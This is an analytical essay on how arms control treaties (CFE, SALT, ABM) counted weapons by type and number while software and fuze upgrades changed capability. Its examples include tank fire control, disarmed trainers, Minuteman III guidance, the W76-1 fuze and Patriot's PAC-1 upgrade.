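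The treaty defined artillery as guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 millimetres and above that mainly fire indirectly, on a high arc toward targets the crew may not see. The negotiators left one Soviet 100-millimetre anti-tank gun off the list because it was relatively inaccurate when fired that way, a rare case of accuracy deciding whether a weapon counted. Better fire control could in principle have removed the reason for excluding the gun.

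The definition of a combat aircraft contains no figures. It covers any fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets" with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction". The American government took that last phrase to include future weapons without projectiles. The definition also covers reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions of such aircraft, but not aircraft built for basic flying training.

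An attack helicopter must be able to use guided weapons and must have "an integrated fire control and aiming system" for them. This system consists of the sensors, computers and displays that the crew uses to find a target and direct a weapon at it. A helicopter with only guns and unguided rockets is a combat support helicopter, and the treaty does not limit the number of these. Whether a helicopter counts towards the limits therefore depends partly on its electronics and software, whereas a vehicle's classification as a tank depends largely on calibre and weight.

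### One entry for every version

Inspectors would often have disagreed if they had had to apply these definitions to each machine, so the negotiators listed the existing types by name and added a type rule like those in SALT II and the INF Treaty. The list includes both the American M-1 and the T-34, a Soviet tank from the Second World War, and each counts as one tank. Likewise, a MiG-15 and a MiG-29 each count as one aircraft.

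The American analysis of these lists, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*, uses the M-60 tank as its example. The list has a single entry for it, covering the M-60A1, an improved M-60A1 and the M-60A3, which the analysis calls slightly modified but externally similar. One of the modifications was to fire control. The M-60A3 replaced the M-60A1's optical rangefinder and mechanical computer with a laser rangefinder and an electronic ballistic computer. So even at the time, the type rule grouped together tanks that differed in how well they could shoot.

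Exceptions depended on visible changes. The Soviet Union had 10,200 MT-LBs, light armoured vehicles that could carry infantry but mostly towed anti-tank guns, and it did not want them counted. As a compromise, it could remove the seats on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points, so that an infantry squad no longer fitted. By the time of signature, the Soviet Union reported only 1,300 unmodified vehicles, and the other 8,900 fell outside the ceilings. A workshop could cut the welds again, but only one vehicle at a time, and an inspector could see the result through an open hatch.

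For each type, the parties exchanged photographs of one example from the side, the front and above, with a measuring gauge in the picture. They also exchanged each tank's type, national name, gun calibre and unladen weight, but only the type and name of combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The treaty's records therefore contained nothing about an aircraft's radar, range, bomb load or software.

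A state had to notify the others when a new model or version of a listed type entered service in the treaty area, and the parties had to start updating the lists within 60 days. The updates did not need ratification, and no new photograph was necessary if the new version looked much like the old one. But Article II, which holds the treaty's main definitions, contains no test for how much a tank has to change before it becomes a new version. The state that owned the tank made the initial decision. Another state that suspected an unreported version could demand an explanation and take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group, but it first had to notice the change.

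In *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, an Argonne National Laboratory study written four months before the treaty was signed, Houser (1990) expected states to report improved models in their data exchanges. Inspectors would then confirm that the new weapon was in place and the old one was gone. This works when an army replaces an old tank with a new one, but if it only updates the software in a tank it keeps, inspectors have no removal to confirm.

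### A tank with a new fire control program

Suppose a state has 1,000 tanks with 120-millimetre guns. The computer in each tank takes the range, the target's speed and the wind, and works out where to point the gun. With the original program, the first shot hits a distant moving target half the time. Then engineers load a program that predicts the target's movement better, and the chance rises to 75 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

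The update leaves the gun's calibre at 120 millimetres and the tank's weight unchanged. If the army gives the upgraded tank a new name, it has to notify the other parties of a new version, and they add the name to their records. If the army keeps the old name and regards the program as routine maintenance, it may report nothing. Either way, the state's tank count stays at 1,000.

If each tank fires one shot, the expected number of hits rises from 500 to 750. The state would have needed 500 more tanks to get the same result with the old program, and it would have had to declare them and fit them under the ceiling.

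The type rule doesn't account for improvements to tanks, because every tank counts as one however good it is. Military analysts of the period had scoring systems that gave better tanks more points. A treaty built on such scores would have required each side to assess the other's fire control, and neither was likely to allow that.

Inspectors would not have found the new program by accident either. On an ordinary visit, they could approach equipment only closely enough to confirm its number and type by eye. The host could cover sensitive items and keep inspectors out of containers less than two metres long, wide or high. These rules protected secrets well enough for 22 governments to accept inspections, and they suited a treaty that counted vehicles.

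### Taking the weapons out of trainers

The treaty did require a close look inside some aircraft. Combat-capable trainers, which are two-seat versions of combat aircraft for an instructor and a student, counted because all versions of a listed type counted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* let each state remove up to 550 of them from the count, including at most 130 MiG-25Us, by permanently disarming them.

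Only seven models qualified, all of them two-seat versions of older Soviet designs. NATO countries could have asked to add their own aircraft to the list, but they trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16. According to the American analysis, these were fully capable of combat and too valuable to disarm.

A state that wanted to use the procedure had to tell the others at least 42 days before it disarmed the first aircraft of a model. It supplied a block diagram of the weapon system, showing the main components, what each one did and how they connected. It also supplied a list of the parts it would remove, a photograph of each part in position, and another of the same place without it.

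Engineers then took out the weapon mountings and launching devices, the panels for selecting, arming and firing weapons, and the electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment with its antennas. If a mounting was part of the airframe, they had to make it unusable. They also removed the weapon system's wiring, or cut out sections of it if they could not reach it all.

Inspectors from other states had no right to watch this work, but they could examine the result. The host had to let them climb into the cockpit, check the serial number and have the escorts open the access panels over the empty spaces. If any state raised a doubt within 30 days of the final notification, the aircraft stayed in the count until the parties had resolved it. These rules suited inspectors, who are best at confirming by sight that a part has been removed.

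### An aircraft with one computer

Aiming equipment and weapon guidance systems had to be removed only if they were "not integral to navigation and flight control systems", because a trainer still has to fly and navigate. This exception probably mattered little for the older Soviet trainers, since most pieces of equipment on them did only one job.

If a single computer in a trainer handles navigation, flight control and weapon aiming, it stays in the aircraft because it is integral to navigation, and whatever is in its memory stays too. The protocol lists units, panels, mountings and wiring for removal, but not programs. The disarmed aircraft must be "incapable of further employment of any type of weapon system", but under the same sentence this is achieved by removing the listed components, which do not include the aiming program. An inspector who opened the access panels would see the computer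 but could not tell whether it still held the code for dropping bombs.

This exception would not matter much if the rest of the procedure worked. An aircraft cannot use an aiming program if it has no mounting for a bomb and no wiring to release it. To rearm the aircraft, the owner would have to refit mountings, panels and cables one aircraft at a time, and inspectors could find the work at their next visit. It is sensible for a treaty concerned with breakout to remove the parts that take longest to restore and exempt the one that is quickest to restore.

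The problem is harder if the aircraft's weapons and flight functions share more than a computer. Suppose the pilot selects weapons on a general display screen, the commands travel along the same data cable as everything else, and the hardpoints under the wings also carry fuel tanks. Engineers then have no separate weapon panel to remove, and they have to leave the cable because the aircraft cannot fly without it. The protocol requires them to disable any element of a general-purpose hardpoint that serves only weapons, but on this aircraft that might be a few small fittings. The owner could comply with every paragraph and still have a trainer that could be turned back into a bomber with little more than those fittings and some software.

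The negotiators never had to solve this problem, because the list of eligible models was "final and not subject to revision". Nobody could later bring a more integrated aircraft under rules written for separate boxes. If the list had been open, the parties would have had to ask for a different physical change, such as wings that could not carry weapons at all. The negotiators were settling a dispute about old Soviet aircraft, and they probably did not have shared computers in mind.

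### How helicopters changed category

Helicopters were harder to sort than aircraft because armies used the same type for different jobs. Houser had predicted that the difference between attack and support helicopters could cause disputes, and noted that American inspectors would only count helicopters and record model numbers. Houser's suggestions included tagging each helicopter with its declared category.

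The treaty's solution was to divide helicopters into three categories. Specialised attack helicopters, such as the American Apache and the Soviet Mi-24, came under a strict type rule, so every version counted. The one exception let the Soviet Union exclude up to 100 Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks in total, which were equipped for reconnaissance and similar tasks. Any beyond that limit counted, however they were equipped.

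Multi-purpose attack helicopters also counted, but combat support helicopters did not, and some types appeared on both lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* cites the Soviet Mi-8 and the British Wessex. For these types, the parties dropped the type rule and classified each helicopter individually. If a state had both versions of a type, every helicopter with any of the listed components for guided weapons counted as an attack helicopter, and the state could declare the rest as support helicopters.

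A state could also take a multi-purpose helicopter out of the count by converting it. This meant removing the attachments for guided weapons and all integrated fire control and aiming systems for them, including the wiring. The helicopter could keep its guns and unguided rockets. The procedure was otherwise much like the one for trainers, with diagrams, photographs and a visit to the cockpit. Each converted helicopter also needed its original serial number stamped into a main structural part of the airframe, so that inspectors could recognise it later.

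The helicopter rules have no exception for equipment that also serves navigation. If one computer runs both navigation and aiming, a literal reading might require the owner to remove both. The owner would no doubt reply that the computer was not a fire control system and that deleting a program was enough. Inspectors could ask the host to switch on a component of the weapon system while they watched, which might have helped, but the host had the right to refuse. Such a request was the nearest the CFE Treaty came to testing what a machine could do.

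The definition of an attack helicopter requires both guided weapons and an integrated aiming system, which leaves another gap that has little to do with computers. Armies can now buy kits that turn an unguided rocket into a laser-guided one that fits the same launch pod, and a soldier on the ground can point the laser. A support helicopter with these rockets could hit a tank from a distance without an integrated aiming system of its own, so its owner could plausibly say that it did not count as an attack helicopter.

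### Whether armed drones count

The treaty mentions drones only as targets. A state could dispose of up to 200 surplus combat aircraft by flying them without a pilot and shooting them down. But the definition of a combat aircraft does not require a pilot. A large drone that takes off from a runway, fires missiles and returns is a fixed-wing aircraft armed and equipped to engage targets, so it counts under the plain wording of the definition.

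The case for counting large armed drones seems clearly stronger than the case against. The rest of the treaty's text offers some support for excluding them, because the negotiators plainly had crewed aircraft in mind. One of their procedures for destroying an aircraft begins with a cut just in front of the cockpit, which a drone does not have. But another procedure, crushing the fuselage by at least 30 per cent, would work on a drone, and the American reading of "other weapons of destruction" shows that at least one government expected the definition to cover future technology. Counting drones also fits the American answer to Russia in the INF dispute, that drones differ from cruise missiles because they come back, since a drone that comes back is hard to describe as anything except an aircraft.

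If the parties accepted this and listed an armed drone, its unarmed reconnaissance version would also count under the type rule. An owner could not keep hundreds of the unarmed version outside the ceiling while storing missiles for them nearby. A type that had never had an armed version would not count until somebody armed one.

Drones that destroy themselves on impact fit the CFE Treaty's categories less well. Such a drone is itself the weapon and resembles a cruise missile, for which the treaty had no category. Under a literal reading, a quadcopter that drops grenades is a combat support helicopter, which has no ceiling. If it had a guided munition and an aiming system, it would be an attack helicopter and count the same as an Apache. The armies fighting in Ukraine use up thousands of small drones every week, so a ceiling of 2,000 would be meaningless unless the parties created a separate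 category for them. That would require the agreement of every state, including those with the most drones.

### Did the treaty do its job?

By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, aircraft and helicopters. They used methods that software cannot reverse. To destroy a tank by cutting, for example, workers had to sever the gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech and cut sections out of the hull. They could instead drop a wrecking ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places. As under the INF Treaty, owners could keep many of the electronics, but an army that put a salvaged fire control computer into another tank still had one tank fewer.

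Limiting numbers was reasonable for the treaty's stated purpose. A surprise invasion of western Europe would have needed thousands of vehicles to take and hold ground, and even a tank with excellent software can be in only one place at a time. The treaty also slowed the use of the remaining equipment. Each group could keep no more than 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units. The rest had to stay in fenced storage sites, and apart from a small allowance for maintenance, the owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing any. In the breakout comparison, this gave the other side about six weeks to react.

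The reductions removed less capability than the number of scrapped weapons suggests, because states chose which ones to scrap. Suppose a state has 5,000 old tanks and 5,000 modern ones, each modern tank is worth two old ones, and the state has to cut its total by a quarter. It will scrap 2,500 old tanks. Measured in old tanks, its force falls from 15,000 to 12,500, a loss of about 17 per cent. The average quality of its tanks rises without any software update. The Soviet Union had also moved a great deal of equipment east of the Urals before it signed, where neither the treaty's ceilings nor its required reductions applied.

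Political changes also deserve part of the credit. The Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, before the treaty entered into force, and this removed most of the danger of the invasion that the ceilings were supposed to prevent. Some of those 50,000 weapons would have rusted away anyway. But the treaty made governments destroy them on a schedule, in front of inspectors, while nobody could be sure how events in Moscow would turn out.

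All the parties kept improving their tanks and aircraft, as the treaty allowed, but the treaty broke down over how many weapons could be where, not over software. When Russia stopped implementing it in 2007, its complaints were about NATO's enlargement, the alliance's refusal to ratify an updated version of the treaty, and the limits on Russian forces near the country's northern and southern borders.

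## How missiles grew more destructive while their number stayed fixed

The agreements of the 1970s capped missile launchers but not accuracy. Over the following decades, the United States and the Soviet Union made their missiles much better at destroying silos without adding launchers. They could do this because a warhead only has to explode close enough to a silo to destroy it, whereas even very good tanks have to be numerous to hold ground.

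### The chance of destroying a silo

A silo is an underground shaft with a heavy lid that protects the missile inside from blast. Its hardness is the blast pressure it can survive, usually given in pounds per square inch (psi). The lethal radius is the distance within which a given warhead produces more pressure than the silo can survive. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads are expected to land.

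If the misses scatter at random around the silo, equally in every direction, the chance that one working warhead destroys it is

P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50 per cent, as the definition of CEP requires.

If a warhead has a lethal radius of 300 metres and a CEP of 400 metres, the ratio of the two is 0.75, its square is about 0.56, and the chance of destroying a silo is about 32 per cent. Cutting the CEP to 200 metres raises the square of the ratio to 2.25 and the chance to about 79 per cent. Four of the less accurate warheads aimed at the same silo would have the same chance of destroying it, because each one fails 68 per cent of the time and 0.68⁴ is about 0.21. Halving the CEP therefore raises the chance as much as quadrupling the number of warheads.

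That equivalence holds when the attacker wants to destroy a particular set of silos. An attacker with plenty of targets would aim the extra warheads at other silos, where they would destroy more. Even so, 100 warheads aimed at 100 different silos would destroy 79 instead of 32.

In practice, an attacker could not make up for poor accuracy by sending four warheads to each silo. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) explains that the first explosion tends to destroy warheads that arrive soon after it, an effect planners call fratricide. Most analysts thought an attacker could manage at most two explosions near each silo, and perhaps only one.

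A warhead's lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of its explosive power, so a designer would need about eight times the power to match the effect of halving the CEP. In an example from the Congressional Budget Office, a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet (about 365 metres) had less than a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 2,000 psi. With a CEP of 600 feet, the chance was almost 90 per cent. These figures fit the formula with a lethal radius of about 330 metres.

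The formula leaves out reliability. If a fifth of the missiles fail in flight, one warhead per silo can never destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos, however accurate the warheads are. The formula also assumes that the misses centre on the silo. If a guidance error makes every warhead land 200 metres too far, the real chance of destroying the silo will be lower than the formula gives.

### The Minuteman III accuracy programme

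The Minuteman III is an American intercontinental missile that originally carried three warheads. The United States had 550 of these missiles in the late 1970s. In February 1978 the Pentagon said that it had completed a programme to improve the missile's accuracy and planned to put new guidance software into every Minuteman III during the 1978 fiscal year. It said the software, along with better geodetic and geophysical data, would "materially improve" the missile's accuracy.

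The data mattered because of how the missile navigates. Its instruments measure acceleration, which its computer adds up to work out speed and position. The instruments cannot sense gravity, so the computer calculates it from a stored model of the Earth. It also needs the exact positions of the silo and the target. A better gravity model or more accurate positions can improve the missile's aim without new parts.

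It is uncertain how much of the gain came from software, because the Pentagon did not separate the effect of the software from that of the data. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes the guidance upgrade of those years as a combination of hardware and software that became operational in July 1979. An Air Force general later said the missile had kept the same guidance set since the late 1960s, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Twentieth Air Force, Northrop Grumman, SMC celebrate Minuteman III completion*. The general's remark and the Pentagon's wording suggest that much of the improvement came from software and data, but the evidence does not support crediting software alone.

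The division made no difference under a treaty that counted launchers. Crews loaded the missile computer's program from a magnetic tape cartridge, and a satellite would have seen the same 550 silos before and after they loaded a new one.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated what an American first strike could do to the Soviet force it expected in 1985, which had 1,398 intercontinental missiles.

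| American missiles used | Soviet missiles destroyed |
|---|---|
| 550 Minuteman III with improved accuracy | about 43% |
| 550 Minuteman III with improved accuracy and Mk-12A warheads | about 64% |
| 300 MX | about 92% |

The Mk-12A was a new warhead with about twice the explosive power of the old one, and the estimate assumed it was also slightly more accurate. It raised the expected number of destroyed Soviet missiles from about 600 to about 890 without adding a missile or a warhead. The estimate assumed that all 550 Minuteman III missiles would carry it, though the Pentagon planned to put it on only 300. The MX, a larger missile then in development, was to carry ten warheads, with half of them expected to land within 400 feet of their targets. In the estimate, 300 MX missiles destroyed more than twice as much as the 550 Minuteman IIIs.

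The table does not show how much the accuracy programme contributed, because even the first row includes it, but the formula gives a rough idea. The estimate assumed a CEP of 700 feet for the improved Minuteman III, which gives each warhead about a 40 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo. If the CEP had been 1,000 feet, the chance would have been about 22 per cent.

The same paper also considered a Soviet attack on the 1,054 American missile silos, using about 264 large missiles and aiming two warheads at each silo. With the same number of missiles and warheads in each case, the attack would destroy about 40 per cent of the American missiles at a CEP of 1,500 feet, about 55 per cent at 1,200 feet, and more than 90 per cent at 600 feet. The paper predicted that SALT II would do little to constrain the Soviet modernisation programme, and mentioned strict limits on flight tests as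 one possible remedy.

These results did not mean that either side could win a nuclear war. Even after losing 90 per cent of its land-based missiles in a surprise attack, the United States would have had more than 4,500 warheads left, mostly on submarines. The estimates were also uncertain. In the most accurate Soviet attack, about 100 American missiles were expected to survive, but there was a 5 per cent chance that 250 would. Accuracy threatened one part of each side's force, the missiles in silos. The Soviet Union relied on these much more than the United States did, and they were the most important part of its force.

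### What Washington could see of Soviet accuracy

In October 1977 the Soviet Union began flight tests of improved versions of its three main multiple-warhead missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the programme using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official. Most of the work went into the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads, and the missile frames hardly changed. One of the three missiles went from carrying eight warheads to ten.

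The earlier versions had CEPs of 650 to 700 metres, and the improved ones had CEPs of about 350 to 430 metres. The Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missiles in both 1980 and 1990.

American intelligence knew the number of missiles well but misjudged their accuracy, crediting the improved missiles with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. The formula squares the CEP, so a modest error in it has a larger effect on the estimated chance of destroying a silo. Against a 2,000 psi silo, a half-megaton warhead has a lethal radius of about 265 metres. Its chance of destroying the silo is about 26 per cent with a CEP of 400 metres and about 54 per cent with a CEP of 250 metres, so the American estimate roughly doubled the apparent threat from each warhead.

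In 1981 American intelligence estimated that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991. By then the supposed threat had helped justify the MX and the Trident II, a more accurate American submarine missile. An improvement that a treaty doesn't count can therefore do harm even when it is smaller than the other side fears. Even if both governments agreed on the number of missiles, they could still disagree badly about what the missiles could do.

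### A shortfall caused by rounding

Software can also make a missile less accurate than its owner intends. In 1999 the Air Force began to replace the ageing guidance electronics in the Minuteman III with a new computer and new software, but kept the instruments that measure the missile's motion. According to *Minuteman III Guidance and Propulsion Replacement Programs*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, accuracy after seven test flights was worse than the Air Force had expected, and investigators found two main sources of error, both in the software.

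One problem was a lack of numerical precision. In some navigation calculations, the program truncated numbers where the designers had meant it to round them. Truncation drops the last digits, so 2.7 becomes 2, while rounding makes it 3. Truncating positive numbers makes them too small, and these errors add up over thousands of steps, whereas rounding errors go both ways and mostly cancel.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a computer updates the missile's speed 20,000 times during powered flight, and each truncation loses an average of 0.0005 millimetres per second. The total error is one centimetre per second, which moves the point of impact by about 60 metres over a flight of 10,000 kilometres. If the computer rounded instead, the point of impact would typically move by less than a metre.

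The other source of error was a small unwanted velocity in the calculations that controlled how the missile pointed its warheads at release. Its effect depended on the flight's direction and shape. On the usual test route, from California to Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands, the errors reinforced each other. On other routes, they might only have widened the scatter. DOT&E considered it fortunate that the test route had exposed the problem.

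The Air Force corrected the software and flew four more tests in the 2002 and 2003 fiscal years, and the bias appeared to be gone. DOT&E had judged the original shortfall slight and thought that better reliability outweighed it. A few lines of arithmetic had made a difference that the missile's designers noticed only after several flights. A foreign government would have been very unlikely to detect either the fault or the repair.

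### The W76-1 fuze

The W76 is the most numerous warhead on American submarines. Between 2008 and about 2019, the United States refurbished some 1,600 of them as the W76-1 to extend their service life, and gave them a new fuze, the device that controls when the warhead explodes. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argued in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* that the fuze had roughly tripled the warhead's power to destroy hardened targets, even though the missile was no more accurate.

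The old fuze exploded the warhead at a height fixed before launch. A warhead comes down at a slant, so one that is going to land too far beyond the silo may first pass over it. Exploding at that moment could still destroy the silo, because an explosion anywhere within a dome-shaped space above the silo is lethal to it. The old fuze could not adjust the height of the explosion to take advantage of this.

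The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude at 60 to 80 kilometres, before the atmosphere has slowed it much, and compares it with the expected altitude at that point. If the warhead is too high, it will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it earlier, while it is still inside the dome. Planners move the aim point slightly beyond the silo so that the fuze can correct more of the errors.

Kristensen and colleagues calculated the new fuze's effect against a Russian silo hardened to 10,000 psi. The missile's CEP and the warhead's lethal radius against such a silo are both about 100 metres, so a warhead with the old fuze had about a 50 per cent chance of destroying it. They estimated that the new fuze raises the chance to 86 per cent. Three old warheads aimed at the same silo would have had a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, which explains the factor of three.

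The factor is correct for that case but easy to misread. If a planner aims each warhead at a different silo, the expected number of silos destroyed per hundred warheads rises from 50 to 86, a factor of 1.7. Most hardened targets are also softer than these silos. Against a 2,000 psi target, one warhead's chance of success rises from 83 to 99 per cent, and two old warheads would already have had a 97 per cent chance. The fuze matters most against the hardest silos, where an attacker wants near certainty with few warheads. The calculation depends on assumed values for silo hardness and warhead accuracy, and it leaves out missiles that fail in flight.

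Officials have disputed how the change is described more than they have disputed the calculation. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, said that the refurbishment "does not provide new military capabilities", according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017). The British Ministry of Defence, whose submarines use the same fuze, said the warhead's destructive power was unchanged. The size of the explosion is unchanged, but whether it destroys a silo also depends on where it happens.

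Other American documents make the official position hard to defend. In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, wrote that a modified fuze would let the W76 meet the hard-target requirement originally set for the Trident II. Pentagon budget papers for 2016 said the fuze would add "an efficient hard target kill capability". The evidence that the fuze made the warhead more capable is strong, even if the size of the improvement is uncertain.

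The fuze is hardware, but it is hidden inside the tip of the warhead's cone-shaped shell. It contains a radar, and factories had to build one for every refurbished warhead, which took about a decade. A rival that learned about the fuze early therefore had time to respond, for example by moving more of its missiles onto trucks. The Minuteman software was supposed to reach all 550 missiles within a year.

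But a warhead count would not have revealed the new fuze. Under New START, a W76-1 counted as one warhead, just as the old W76 had. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets rose from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent in a decade, while the total number of warheads fell. They think most officials were watching the number of warheads and so missed the change.

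Arms control had also given the Navy a reason to want the fuze. START II, signed in 1993 but never in force, would have required the United States to retire the MX, its best weapon against silos. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Navy upgraded the W76 to help replace that capability. A 1994 government study had also noted a benefit for arms control: submarines with better fuzes could cover the same Russian targets with fewer warheads.

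## When software gives a weapon a new role

New guidance software made the Minuteman III better at its existing role, but software can also give a weapon a new role. That is harder to regulate by treaty, because treaties often classify weapons by purpose. A missile for shooting down aircraft may fall under different rules from one for shooting down nuclear warheads.

The best-documented example is Patriot, an air defence system that the US Army sent to Europe in 1985 to shoot down aircraft. In 1988, the Army released software that let it intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well.

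### The PAC-1 upgrade

A Patriot battery typically has one radar, a computerized control station, and eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar is a phased array, a flat panel of more than 5,000 small elements. A computer points the beam by adjusting the signals from the elements, so software largely determines where the radar points. A ballistic missile drops steeply from a great height, and a radar using a search pattern meant for aircraft may detect it too late.

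*Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003) describes two main changes in the upgrade, which the Army called PAC-1. One changed the radar's search pattern and added a high-altitude mode for finding and tracking ballistic missiles. The other changed the Patriot missile's path so that it flew roughly the reverse of the incoming missile's trajectory. The Army was mainly worried about the SS-21, an accurate Soviet missile that could have hit the Patriot batteries themselves.

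Raytheon, the manufacturer, received the software contract in June 1985 and had completed and validated the changes by July 1986. In September 1986, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a Patriot intercepted a Lance, an American missile similar to the SS-21. The Army released the software in July 1988. It had reached every Patriot unit by the end of 1989, according to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, a report for Congress (Hildreth and Zinsmeister 1991). The programming therefore took about a year, and testing and distribution took about three more.

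The new role was possible because the hardware could already support it. In the 1960s, the Army wanted one system that could stop both aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Hildreth and Zinsmeister write that the Secretary of Defense dropped the missile requirement in 1974 to save money, but the system kept its fast interceptor and electronically steered radar. PAC-1 restored part of the original plan. A rival trying to predict which weapons might change roles overnight would learn more from what their hardware can do than from their current roles.

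### Why PAC-2 needed new hardware

The Lance test also showed the limits of the software. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a US Army history of the Gulf War, explains that Patriot could knock a missile off course but probably would not destroy its warhead. That may be enough to save an airfield or a radar, but it is much less useful in a city, where a warhead that misses its target will probably hit something else.

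A Patriot interceptor does not have to hit its target, because its fuze sets off the warhead nearby and the explosion sprays the target with metal fragments. The interceptor and a ballistic missile can approach each other at about 3 kilometres per second, so a delay of one millisecond shifts the burst by 3 metres relative to the target. The missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were about 11 metres long, with the warhead at the front. If the fuze reacted four milliseconds late, the fragments would pass behind the missile, and with a shorter delay they might hit only the fuel tank.

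The second upgrade, PAC-2, therefore needed new hardware as well as new software. It included a faster fuze and a warhead with larger, heavier fragments that could break through the shell around the enemy warhead.

PAC-2 hardware took much longer to arrive. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, only three PAC-2 missiles existed, all being used for tests at White Sands. The Army flew them to Saudi Arabia with "experimental" still stencilled on their sides. Factories then worked around the clock, and Patriot units fired 158 PAC-2s during the war. During the same crisis, the Army produced and installed six new versions of the software.

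Analysts still disagree about how well the combination worked. Hildreth and Zinsmeister report that Patriot intercepted 45 of the 47 Iraqi missiles it engaged, but they also cite a warhead interception rate of 44 per cent in Israel, where the army counted success more strictly. CSIS's *Patriot* describes later studies as inconclusive. The software had clearly given Patriot a new role, even if the system sometimes performed it badly.

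The Patriot's worst failure came from its software. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery there did not fire at it. A small error in how the battery's computer converted time had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

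### Testing "in an ABM mode"

Upgrades like PAC-1 mattered to the Soviet Union because the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles that it and the United States aimed at each other. Each side could have two defended sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The treaty did not count air defence missiles, which both sides had in large numbers. If either side could quietly upgrade those to stop strategic warheads, the limit of 100 interceptors would do little to restrict its defences.

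In Article VI, each side promised not to give its non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The Department of State (1972), in its analysis for the President, gave modifying air defence missiles as an example of what the first promise ruled out. That promise applied equally to changes in software and changes in parts. But the treaty relied on national technical means of verification, such as satellites, which cannot photograph a capability stored in a computer. The ban on tests gave each side something it could watch for. It also worked as a type rule, because any interceptor or radar of a type tested in an ABM mode counted as an ABM component.

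The ABM Treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode", but *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records the American reading. An interceptor would qualify if, for example, it flew against a target with the trajectory of a strategic missile, climbed to an altitude inconsistent with air defence, or took part in a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range. A radar would qualify if it made measurements on a target of that kind during re-entry. All of these events are visible from outside, and they count whether engineers changed the hardware or only the software.

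Radars were the hardest case. The two governments agreed on a fuller definition in 1978 but kept it classified. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978), a public companion statement by the American commissioner, records that a radar did not count as tracking a strategic missile merely because the missile passed through its field of view. This was sensible, since missiles will inevitably cross a large radar's view. But with a phased array, the difference between seeing a missile and tracking it lies mostly in the software. The other side could listen for a beam that followed the missile, but it could not see what the computer did with the echoes.

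The two sides later narrowed that gap through an understanding of the Standing Consultative Commission (1985), the treaty's joint body for compliance questions. Each agreed not to launch strategic missiles toward an ABM test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air defence equipment was operating there. An air defence crew with secret new software would therefore have had no missiles to practise on at the range.

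PAC-1 seems to have stayed well within these rules. The Lance was a battlefield missile with a range of little more than 100 kilometres. The Army history says that the United States saw no violation because the improved Patriot could not destroy a Soviet intercontinental missile. Hildreth and Zinsmeister note that Congress kept warning the Pentagon to stay within the treaty. In the mid-1980s, some in the United States also suspected that the SA-12, a Soviet air defence missile, could shoot down American submarine-launched missiles.

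### The speed limits of 1997

After the Gulf War, the United States wanted better defences against theatre missiles, which are meant for use within one region. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences, but it also did not define the boundary between theatre and strategic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* traces the problem to the Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine-launched missile that the two sides had treated as strategic in 1972, though its range was only 1,400 kilometres. By that standard, any system that could stop a longer-range missile might count as an ABM system. By the 1990s, China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres.

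The United States proposed that the treaty cover only systems that had demonstrated they could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reportedly peaked at about that speed, and modern strategic missiles at 7 or more. Russia rejected the proposal because an American interceptor might be able to stop strategic missiles without ever having been tested against one. It wanted to lower the threshold for target speed to 3 kilometres per second and to treat any interceptor faster than that as an ABM interceptor.

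The compromise is in the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), which the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed on 26 September 1997.

| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | up to 3 km/s | above 3 km/s |
| Maximum speed of test targets | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum range of test targets | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
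| Result of staying within the limits | system complies with Article VI | each state still judges its own system |

The second statement also banned space-based interceptors. Both statements counted a missile as an interceptor in all its launches if a state had tested it even once against a ballistic target. A state therefore could not launch the same missile at a higher speed without a target and claim that it was not an interceptor.

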